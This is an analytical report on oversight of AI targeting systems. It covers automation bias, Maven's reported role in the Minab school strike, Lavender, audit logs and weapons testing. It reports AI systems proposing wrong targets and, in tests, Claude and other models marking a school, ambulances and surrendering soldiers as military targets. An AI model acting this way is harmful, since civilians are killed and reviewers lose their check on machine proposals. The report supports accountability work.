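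Correctly identifying an object does not establish its legal status. In the Barisha raid, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show whether the men inside were fighters. If there is doubt about whether a school, a home or a place of worship is in military use, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has instructed commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A high score from a recommender is only part of that information, and reviewers need to know what produced it.

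The collateral damage estimate cannot correct a misidentified target. It uses the weapon, the type of building and the people likely to be nearby to predict harm to civilians, but the prediction depends on the target having been identified correctly. If a barracks has become a clinic, the estimate may count the patients as soldiers.

CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Units therefore have to work out much of the detail themselves. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

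### Why most proposals can be wrong

Suppose a recommender scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. A salesperson could fairly call it 95 percent accurate, but most of its proposals would be wrong:

- Correct proposals: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Wrong proposals: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share that are correct: 95 ÷ 590 = 16 percent

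This happens because real targets are rare. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same software would make 4,750 correct proposals and 250 wrong ones, so 95 percent would be right. Software that performs well on a test set full of tanks, or in a tank battle, can therefore make mostly wrong proposals in a city. Reviewers need to know roughly how common targets are in the area they are searching, which they can't learn from the software's accuracy score.

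Checking all 590 proposals takes one person 3.3 hours at 20 seconds each and 98 hours at 10 minutes each. Ten reviewers could do the longer check in about 10 hours. A headquarters can shorten the list by setting the software to flag only the clearest matches, but the software will then miss more real targets.

Public figures for real systems are scarce. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, this fell below 30 percent for Maven. These numbers cannot replace the invented ones above, because the software has changed since then and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. Still, they suggest that weather should affect how much a reviewer trusts a proposal.

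### How fusion can create false agreement

A second source helps a great deal if it is independent. If another independent sensor of the same quality examines the 590 proposals, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real targets but only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78 percent of the confirmed proposals are correct.

Before the scan, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. The software is 19 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds by 19, to give 19 to 99. A second, independent flag multiplies them by 19 again, to give 361 to 99.

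A second source that only repeats the first adds nothing, and even a little repetition makes it much less useful. In the table below, the second source copies the first for a share of the objects and is independent for the rest.

| How often the second source copies the first | Real targets left | False targets left | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| One time in five | 91 | 119 | 43% |
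| Half the time | 93 | 260 | 26% |
| Always | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Fusion software can hide the fact that several sources repeat the same information. An old database entry may feed a map, an intelligence summary and a target list, which appear on the screen as three sources in agreement. Two allies may pass on the same informant's report under different reference numbers. An analyst who sees a yellow box marked "launcher" before looking at the video is also not fully independent of the software that drew the box.

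Different sensors can also produce the same error. If an enemy builds a decoy that looks like a tank and gives off heat like one, a camera and a heat sensor may both identify it as a tank. For this calculation, two sources are independent only if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

A fusion system could help by showing where each item came from and counting repeated reports once. Without these features, a reviewer can still ask which of the apparent sources would change if the first one were wrong. If all of them would, the reviewer has only one source.

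### Experiments on automation bias

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers judge each proposal on its merits, but they may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Several experiments have measured something close to it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published the largest such experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance on the advice also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves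 and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This result is slightly worrying for training, because a short course might give officers just enough knowledge to trust the software too much. But participants were not assigned to different levels of knowledge, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes a simulated drone mission in which participants classified people in images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Giving the robot a physical body made no difference, though participants trusted a more humanlike virtual robot modestly more. They had seen each image only for a moment, so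 they had some reason to doubt themselves. Real reviewers who get 20 seconds per target may be in a similar position.

Language models raise the same problem because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received error-free advice. The trial was small and in another profession, but it suggests that training does not remove the bias.

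None of these participants was a serving targeting officer. Experienced officers might do better because they know what a launcher looks like from above, or worse because they are tired and under pressure to deliver targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias and short decision windows "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". The experiments support the concern but do not show that supervision always fails.

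A headquarters could measure the problem among its own staff by adding proposals it knows to be wrong during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Varying the time per proposal would show how quickly checking gets worse as reviewers have less time. This would be more useful than asking officers whether they trust the software.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations of cursory review concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender, which deals with people.

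The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Early in the war, they said, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

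If the first and third of these figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This error rate is lower than in the invented example. But a 20-second check that someone is male would correct hardly any of these errors, since most men in Gaza were not militants.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives. The dispute is partly about what to call the software, but the more important issue is how carefully analysts examined each target, which a written requirement cannot show.

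The Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that a machine activated in 2021 produced 100 targets a day, when the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The military said the Gospel makes recommendations to human analysts, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation to match the person's identification completely. A match would be reassuring if the analysts worked independently, but automation bias could produce one if they see the recommendation first.

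### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States also had a surge of targets in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at 13,000 after a month of war with Iran. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in March that every American combatant command already used Maven. That month, according to CSIS, the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it stable funding.

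Maven was generating and prioritising these targets as well as displaying them, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in Maven, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would make the final decisions applied to this campaign.

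The reports give less detail about how long those humans had. Planners assessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. In earlier conflicts, staff could need hours to prepare a proposed target list and check whether each target suited the operation's objectives. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes. Checking 1,000 targets once, for 10 minutes each, would take 167 working hours, which a team of 20 could manage in a day. Thorough review at this scale is therefore possible, but only if a headquarters assigns enough people.

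Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window to examine the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. He also warned that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software does most of the work of combining intelligence. A flaw in a shared system can affect every target that passes through it, not just those handled by one careless analyst.

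### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in conflict, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported in March that a US military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the attack. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so most public information about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

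NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes Bloomberg's investigation in detail. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility, although satellite images showed that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

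The Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts for users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" at the start of the war. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they believed this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

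The reported role of AI is more limited than some headlines suggest. Officials told Bloomberg that the wrongly classified site went into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's summary that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI "contributed" to the attack. NDTV's headline presents one of these factors as the cause.

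Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification reportedly stayed high throughout.

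In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a conclusion that does not depend on what the software did. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission said that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The mission's report is not legally binding, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department gave its findings no credibility.

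NDTV reports that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, and that no rule required it. Officials said such a review could have reduced the risk to civilians. By the time of the strike, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one. Making the review mandatory would help only if the Pentagon also restored the staff, since one person could not have examined 1,000 targets in a few days.

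Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

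### Using AI to challenge a target

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies. Zee News cited a person familiar with the matter as saying the functions had already found some anomalies. This is a better use of the software than producing a longer list of targets. However, re-examining the same intelligence cannot supply facts that nobody entered.

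According to NDTV, targeting experts have suggested a more independent check, in which software would compare each proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps, which do not depend on the military database, and send any anomaly to a person. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could plant false entries, so a "school" label should not automatically cancel a strike, but it would give the reviewer a specific reason to look again.

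General-purpose AI models look less promising as a check. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals published tests of models from eight companies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a test that used public satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025. The images showed a wall between the school and the base. Researchers asked the models to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any other model, in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real and 72 percent when told they came from a video game. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes, and that in other scenarios models misidentified ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

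The test does not show what caused the real strike. The researchers also counted any box that covered the school as an error, which could have included a box drawn loosely around the neighbouring base. Anthropic said that the test measured image recognition rather than competence in a real operation, that such use breaks its rules, and that it was adding safeguards. Even so, a model that often marks this school in recent images would be a poor second check on a similar site. Using several models might not solve the problem, because the same feature of the image could cause errors in all of them.

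### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

A few weeks after the Minab strike, the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also contains new material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multiyear process, and it isn't clear whether they reflect lessons from the war.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that commanders "remain in charge of every decision." That assurance is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting, because it describes present systems and the chapter describes possible later ones. The assurance does not guarantee that the present arrangement will last.

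The change could matter greatly when reviewers run out of time. Suppose they get through only 200 of the 590 proposals in the example. If a person must initiate each attack, the other 390 proposals lapse. If AI initiates attacks and they proceed unless somebody objects, all 390 go ahead, and about 327 of them are wrong. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the doctrine whether "monitoring" would work this way. A future rule should specify what happens to unreviewed proposals, and the safe default is that they lapse.

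According to NDTV, the doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI but does not provide them.

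The doctrine's advice on corroboration needs more detail. It suggests that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate the information collected. This works if the platforms made separate observations. If they drew on the same old record, the software would find that their data agreed, and the reviewer would become more confident in the target without having any more evidence.

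## Keeping records that allow an audit

When software reports that several sources agree on a target, an officer may have no time to check whether they all repeat the same old entry. An auditor can still check later, but only if the system recorded where each item came from.

### What the directive and the AI principles require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How strict this requirement is depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference, so it is presumably stricter for a missile than for a jammer. The directive does not define the relevant personnel. They probably include testers, operators and investigators, but the phrase gives the public no right to see anything. It also requires that personnel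 be able to explain the technology, which is different from requiring the system to generate its own explanations.

That requirement covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply to its AI in general, including recommenders and fusion software. The "traceable" principle calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation", and NATO's traceability principle is even less specific.

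Both American passages are mostly about designing and building a system. The directive does not expressly require a log of each engagement. The director of operational test and evaluation, who sets the standards for collecting data after fielding, could choose to require one.

### Explaining, tracing and reconstructing

Suppose a recommender labels a truck as a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike, and the truck turns out to have been carrying water. An explanation would identify what produced the label, such as a long shape on the back of the truck. Tracing would identify the model version and its training images. A reconstruction would establish what the officer saw, how long the officer looked at it and what the missile hit.

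People often offer one of these in place of another. But a good explanation of the label does not show that the officer read it, and a supplier with perfect records of its training images may know nothing about the day of the strike. A log can show that the officer approved the target in nine seconds without showing why the software proposed it.

### The September 2026 software instruction

The newest American rule on such records is in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer signed this instruction on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. The instruction covers all the department's software except early research and prototypes that have not moved into acquisition or operational use. It therefore applies to a recommender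 even if the recommender is not part of a weapon.

The instruction requires software teams to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". This sentence comes from a part about developers who use AI to write code. Read literally, it requires a team to record which language model a programmer used to write part of a targeting program, but not which model ranked the targets. The same paragraph gives "traceability of AI-driven components" as a purpose, which supports a wider reading, and a careful team would record both. If a team recorded only its coding assistants, though, an auditor could probably call this poor practice but not a breach.

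Other parts of the instruction are more useful to an auditor. Software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components and how its developers built it, including a cryptographic chain of custody that helps reveal tampering. Each AI capability needs performance benchmarks, which its owners must check before deployment and monitor during use. None of this records what a user saw or decided. The department's organisations can also request exceptions, so an auditor should ask whether a programme has one. MeriTalk mentions exemptions for some classified and intelligence code, but in the instruction these apply to sharing code, not to keeping records about it.

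A Department of Defense test manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), partly fills the gap on models. It requires test strategies for AI systems to include a model card, a short document on a model's purpose and its performance in various conditions, and a data card, a similar document for a dataset. Test plans must also track versions of data and models. However, the manual excludes generative AI, so it would not require a model card for a language model like Claude, which was reportedly part of Maven during the war with Iran.

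The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers a Responsible AI Toolkit with templates for both cards. In the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, programme teams answer questions such as who collected and labelled the data, and whether a matrix links each model version to its test results. For deployment, the CDAO also wants procedures for auditing operational users and finding the root causes of failures. This comes closest to asking for records of use, but the toolkit is only guidance.

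A draft civilian standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is also intended to support the EU AI Act. It sets common requirements for recording events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. The Act cannot impose it on an army. But a company that sells high-risk fusion software to a border agency will have to build in logging, and an army that buys the same product can ask for the logging to stay switched on.

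### What belongs in the file

In the table, "published" means that an American rule or principle calls for the item, at least for some systems. "Inferred" means that no public rule names it, but an auditor could hardly check compliance with a published rule without it.

| Item | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | What the system is for and where it performs badly | Published: AI principles, test manual |
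| Data origin | Who collected and labelled the data, and any changes | Published: directive, AI principles, test manual |
| Model and software versions | An identifier for each version and its dates of use | Published: software instruction for software, test manual for models; dates of use inferred |
| Test results | Results for each version, including failures | Published: software instruction |
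| Approvals and exemptions | The senior approval, or the written reason for not needing one | Published for weapons; inferred for separate recommenders |
| Operator training | Who trained, when, and on which version | Published for weapons, as a certification; details inferred |
| Configuration at the time of use | Thresholds, target types, and limits of time and area | Inferred from the duty to use a weapon as approved |
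| Inputs shown | What was on the screen, with the source and age of each item | Inferred from "auditable" data sources |
| Recommendation | The proposal, its score and any explanation | Inferred from the "traceable" principle |
| Human changes | Edits, rejections and overrides, with names | Inferred from the principle that people remain responsible |
| Time taken | The time from opening a proposal to deciding on it | Inferred from the standard of human judgment |
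| Outcome | What the weapon hit, compared with what the officer approved | Partly published: testers must document unexpected outcomes |

The published requirements mostly concern how people built and tested the system, while the requirements to keep records of a particular attack are mostly inferred. A programme office could therefore meet the published requirements and still be unable to establish what happened in an attack. It should write the inferred requirements into its contracts and procedures without waiting for a rule. Auditors should also check for rules set by individual commands. For example, Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) is mandatory within that command.

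The file should include rejected proposals, because a list of approvals cannot show whether an officer ever refused one. The time taken for each decision is also useful, but it is easy to manipulate: if officers learn that approvals under a minute attract attention, some will wait a minute before they click. Recorded times will still expose impossible claims, such as forty careful approvals in four minutes. The unit under audit should not be able to edit its own log.

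### One mistaken strike with two sets of records

An invented case shows how much the records of use matter. Fusion software keeps a "track" for each moving object, which it updates as sensors detect the object again. Here it confuses two vehicles, and the full log contains the following:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | Radar follows a rocket launcher (track 17), and a drone's camera follows a water truck (track 23) |
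| 14:06:40 | The vehicles pass each other under trees, and both sensors lose them |
| 14:06:55 | The camera finds the water truck again, and the software merges the two tracks, with a match score of 0.72 against a threshold of 0.70 |
| 14:09:20 | The recommender proposes a strike on the merged track, labelled "launcher, 2 sources" |
| 14:09:31 | A major opens the proposal, which shows the truck's position beside a picture of the launcher from that morning |
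| 14:09:52 | The major approves the proposal without changes |
| 14:13:10 | A missile hits the water truck |

The configuration record shows that a staff officer lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 two days earlier because duplicate tracks were cluttering the screen.

An auditor can now run the same software version on the same inputs with the old threshold of 0.85. The tracks stay separate because their match scored only 0.72. The log also records that the major spent 21 seconds on a screen that hid the merge. More usefully, the auditor can search for every other merge that scored between 0.70 and 0.85 since the threshold changed. If there are 60, and four are on the current target list, somebody can check those four before anyone fires at them.

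Now suppose the only record is "14:09:52, track 17, launcher, approved", with the major's name. Investigators cannot tell from this that the software merged anything. As far as they know, the missile might have missed a real launcher, or an analyst might have misidentified the truck that morning. Investigators may be able to recover the drone video, and they can interview the major, who will hardly remember those 21 seconds after a busy week. They will probably blame the major, whose name is the only one they have, and recommend more training, leaving the threshold at 0.70 and the four doubtful targets on the list.

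An incomplete record can also protect someone who deserves blame. If the screen had shown a warning about the merge and the major had dismissed it, nobody could prove that this had happened.

Even full logs can be as useless as the analysts' notes on the Minab school if nobody connects the systems that hold them. Investigators cannot easily match entries when every system numbers targets differently, so each target needs a single identifier from the first image to the strike.

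The file should also show what users knew about the software's limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites two people familiar with Palantir's contracts, who said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. A written statement of Maven's limits, with a record of who had trained on it, would at least show whether anyone had told Central Command's staff not to rely on the software to flag stale intelligence.

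### Secrecy, storage and misleading explanations

A full log reveals what sensors can see and how a headquarters picks targets, so its owners will classify it. Classification limits who can read the log but doesn't justify failing to keep one. The software instruction applies even to special access programmes, which have extra secrecy controls, and tells staff how to mark and handle sensitive evidence. Auditors from outside the unit need the right clearances, which should be feasible because the Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employees with high-level clearances already work at Central Command's headquarters. Public reports could give the number of audits and their main findings, without locations or sensor details.

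Suppliers have secrets too, so auditors depend on the contract for access as much as weapons-review lawyers do. Under the test manual, testers should help shape contracts so that they get access to training data, models and the developer's version-control systems. If a supplier won't hand over a model, the contract could let auditors examine it on the supplier's premises, or have a third party hold a copy and release it after a serious incident. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's acquisition process can keep pace with changing data and models. For an audit, the contract has to cover every version the supplier releases. The auditor in the invented case could not have rerun the software if the supplier had deleted the old version.

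Storage is harder at the "tactical edge", meaning equipment near the fighting with little memory and a poor connection. The Dunlin, the invented tank-hunting munition, also destroys its memory when it attacks. Suppose its camera produces 5 megabits of video a second. A 40-minute flight would then produce 1.5 gigabytes, which would take 33 hours to send at 100 kilobits a second. A log of the main events with ten still pictures might come to 2 megabytes, which the same link could send in under three minutes. The Dunlin should therefore send the small log during the flight, and its crew should keep a pre-launch copy of its version, settings and search area.

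If jamming cuts the link for the whole flight, that copy may be all that survives. The file should record this and name whoever accepted the gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) provides a precedent. It allows officials to accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system's security only if they document and justify it.

Explanations are the least reliable part of the file. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) lists the opacity of some AI models as one reason testers cannot test them comprehensively. Software can give a fluent reason for a recommendation even when that reason played no part in producing it. The toolkit encourages teams to include explanations automatically in a system's output, which is worth doing if users understand that the stated reason may not be the real one.

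An auditor should keep the software's explanation as evidence of what the officer read, and separately test what caused the recommendation. Suppose the explanation for flagging a truck is a long tube on its back. The auditor blanks out the tube and the score stays at 0.90, then blanks out the military road beside the truck and the score drops to 0.30. The road affected the score far more than the tube did, even though the explanation cited the tube. Many AI models are partly random, so the auditor should repeat each run many times before relying on the difference.

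## Testing from design through every later change

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon should test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before fielding them and after later changes. This testing might find errors that an auditor would otherwise look for by rerunning the software after a mistaken strike. The section applies regardless of how the Pentagon buys a weapon, and it covers weapons that are exempt from senior review.

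### From the specification to withdrawal

The table follows the directive's sequence and adds withdrawal at the end. The examples use the Dunlin, the invented munition that searches for one model of tank.

| Stage | What testers want to know | Example for the Dunlin |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Did engineers build it to its specification, and does it serve its intended use? | The search ends at 40 minutes, and 40 minutes is long enough to find tanks |
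| Developmental tests | Where does the design fail, while engineers can still fix it? | Passes over tractors in fog |
| Operational tests | Can ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts? | A crew launches it while an opposing team jams it and moves decoys |
| Data collection after fielding | Does it behave in service as it did in the tests? | Comparing each attack with what the crew intended |
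| Regression tests | Has a change damaged something that used to work? | Rerunning old pictures of tractors after retraining |
| Withdrawal | Should units stop using it? | Recalling a version that mistakes a new truck for the tank |

The Department of Defense requires tests to show that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the tests depend on how good those requirements are. If the Dunlin's requirements don't mention fog, it could pass the tests and still fail in fog. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. It also notes that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts without human control.

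To test a weapon against an enemy who adapts, a programme needs an opposing team that can change its decoys and jamming between trials. If the team has to follow a script, the test shows only that the weapon can defeat the scripted tactics.

Section 3 has no withdrawal stage. It requires monitoring to identify when a weapon needs more tests, but it doesn't require units to stop using the weapon in the meantime. The nearest rule is the principle that engineers must be able to deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour, which doesn't cover weapons without AI. A programme office should therefore decide before fielding what would make it withdraw a version, who can order the withdrawal, and how to check that no unit still has the old software. It also has to make sure that someone monitors the weapon after fielding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,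 report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

### Emergent behaviour and operating states

Testers also have to look for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises when parts of a system interact. Suppose engineers let Dunlins share detections by radio, and each one raises its confidence when another reports a tank nearby. One Dunlin detects a tractor and reports a possible tank with 60 percent confidence. Another detects the same tractor and, because of that report, sets its own confidence at 75 percent. The first Dunlin treats this as confirmation, raises its confidence to 90 percent and attacks. Neither Dunlin would have attacked the tractor on its own, so tests of a single munition could not have revealed the problem.

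It helps to list everything the weapon can be doing at a given moment. The directive's term for the weapon's status is an "operating state", and a "state transition matrix" shows which states can follow which. A simple matrix for a single Dunlin might look like this, where "holding" means circling without looking for targets:

| From | To searching | To holding | To attacking | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
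| Searching | – | Yes, if it loses its position | Yes, if it recognises a tank | Yes, after 40 minutes |
| Holding | Yes, if it finds its position again | – | No | Yes, after one minute |
| Attacking | No | No | – | Yes, if the crew calls it off |
| Disarmed | No | No | No | – |

An update that helps the weapon recognise the same tank slightly faster does not change the matrix, so regression tests may be enough. If an update adds a new state, such as a power-saving search with a lower-resolution camera, additional tests are needed of how the weapon behaves in that state.

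Letting the Dunlin go straight from holding to attacking would change one "No" in the matrix to "Yes", perhaps with a single line of code. But all the earlier jamming tests relied on a Dunlin being unable to attack without its position. Under the directive, a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon. The director of operational test and evaluation decides, and has a lot of discretion because adding any new state also changes the matrix, by adding a row and a column.

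The matrix shows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. Retraining could make the Dunlin ten times as likely to attack a tractor without changing any entry in the matrix. Programme offices should therefore treat retraining as a separate reason to retest, along with new sensors, new regions, new enemy decoys and any attack that nobody can explain. These reasons resemble the ones for reopening senior approval, but the threshold for retesting is lower because every change to a weapon needs some testing.

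### The manual for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detail and also requires the model cards and data cards that auditors use. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it without amendments in July 2026.

The manual covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to recommenders and fusion software. It excludes generative AI, such as the Claude model in Maven, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The exclusion lasts until test methods for both mature.

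One of its best rules is that testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples. The developers train a model on one set, tune it on another, and share a further set with the testers so that both can measure its performance. Without the independent set, even honest developers could keep adjusting a model until it did well on the pictures they knew.

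The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting after fielding. Test organisations must support ways of detecting when incoming data drift from what the model was tested on. They must also support ways of reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode, which is the closest the manual comes to providing for withdrawal.

It also suggests combinatorial testing, which looks for failures that occur only when several conditions coincide. With five kinds of terrain, five decoys, four kinds of weather, four kinds of jamming and three times of day, the Dunlin could face 1,200 combinations. A common shortcut is to cover every pair of conditions at least once, which takes only 25 well-chosen trials. This could reveal a failure that occurs in fog with jamming, but might miss one that occurs only when a particular decoy is also present. The 25 trials also cannot establish how often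 a weapon fails.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Army wants 95 percent confidence that the Dunlin wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* passes without a wrong attack would be 0.999 to the power *n*. Testers need enough passes to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

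If they allow one wrong attack, they need about 4,740 passes, but the test is less likely to fail a good weapon. The last column shows how often a weapon ten times better than required, with a true rate of 1 wrong attack in 10,000, would pass.

| Wrong attacks allowed | Passes needed | Chance that the better weapon passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

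The office has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 passes, sees one wrong attack and continues to 4,740, it has given the weapon two chances to pass the test. This lowers the office's confidence from 95 percent to about 92 percent.

The Dunlin's test record looks weak by this standard. It dived at a tractor 3 times in 400 passes before the engineers changed the software, and made no such errors afterwards. If the later round also had 400 passes, it would rule out only error rates above about 0.75 percent, the same rate as in the first round. The change probably helped, but the test falls far short of showing an error rate as low as 1 in 1,000.

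Even that rate may be too high, since in the earlier search example it meant about one wrong attack every ten flights. Reducing that to one every 1,000 flights would require a rate of 1 in 100,000 per vehicle, and showing that the actual rate is below that would take about 300,000 passes without an error.

All these figures assume independent trials. If the software reacts to a given truck in the same way every time, 3,000 passes over 30 trucks count as only 30 trials, and a test with no errors rules out only error rates above 9.5 percent. The trials also have to resemble the battlefield, where an enemy can choose the conditions. If the enemy finds a decoy that reliably fools the Dunlin, it will soon use that decoy everywhere, and the average error rate from the tests will be a very poor guide to the error rate in battle.

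### What simulation can add

At 20 field passes a day, 2,995 passes take 150 days and 300,000 take about 41 years. Testers therefore need simulation, which can also cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The Pentagon combines "live, virtual and constructive" tests, meaning real people with real equipment, real people in simulators, and forces that exist only in software.

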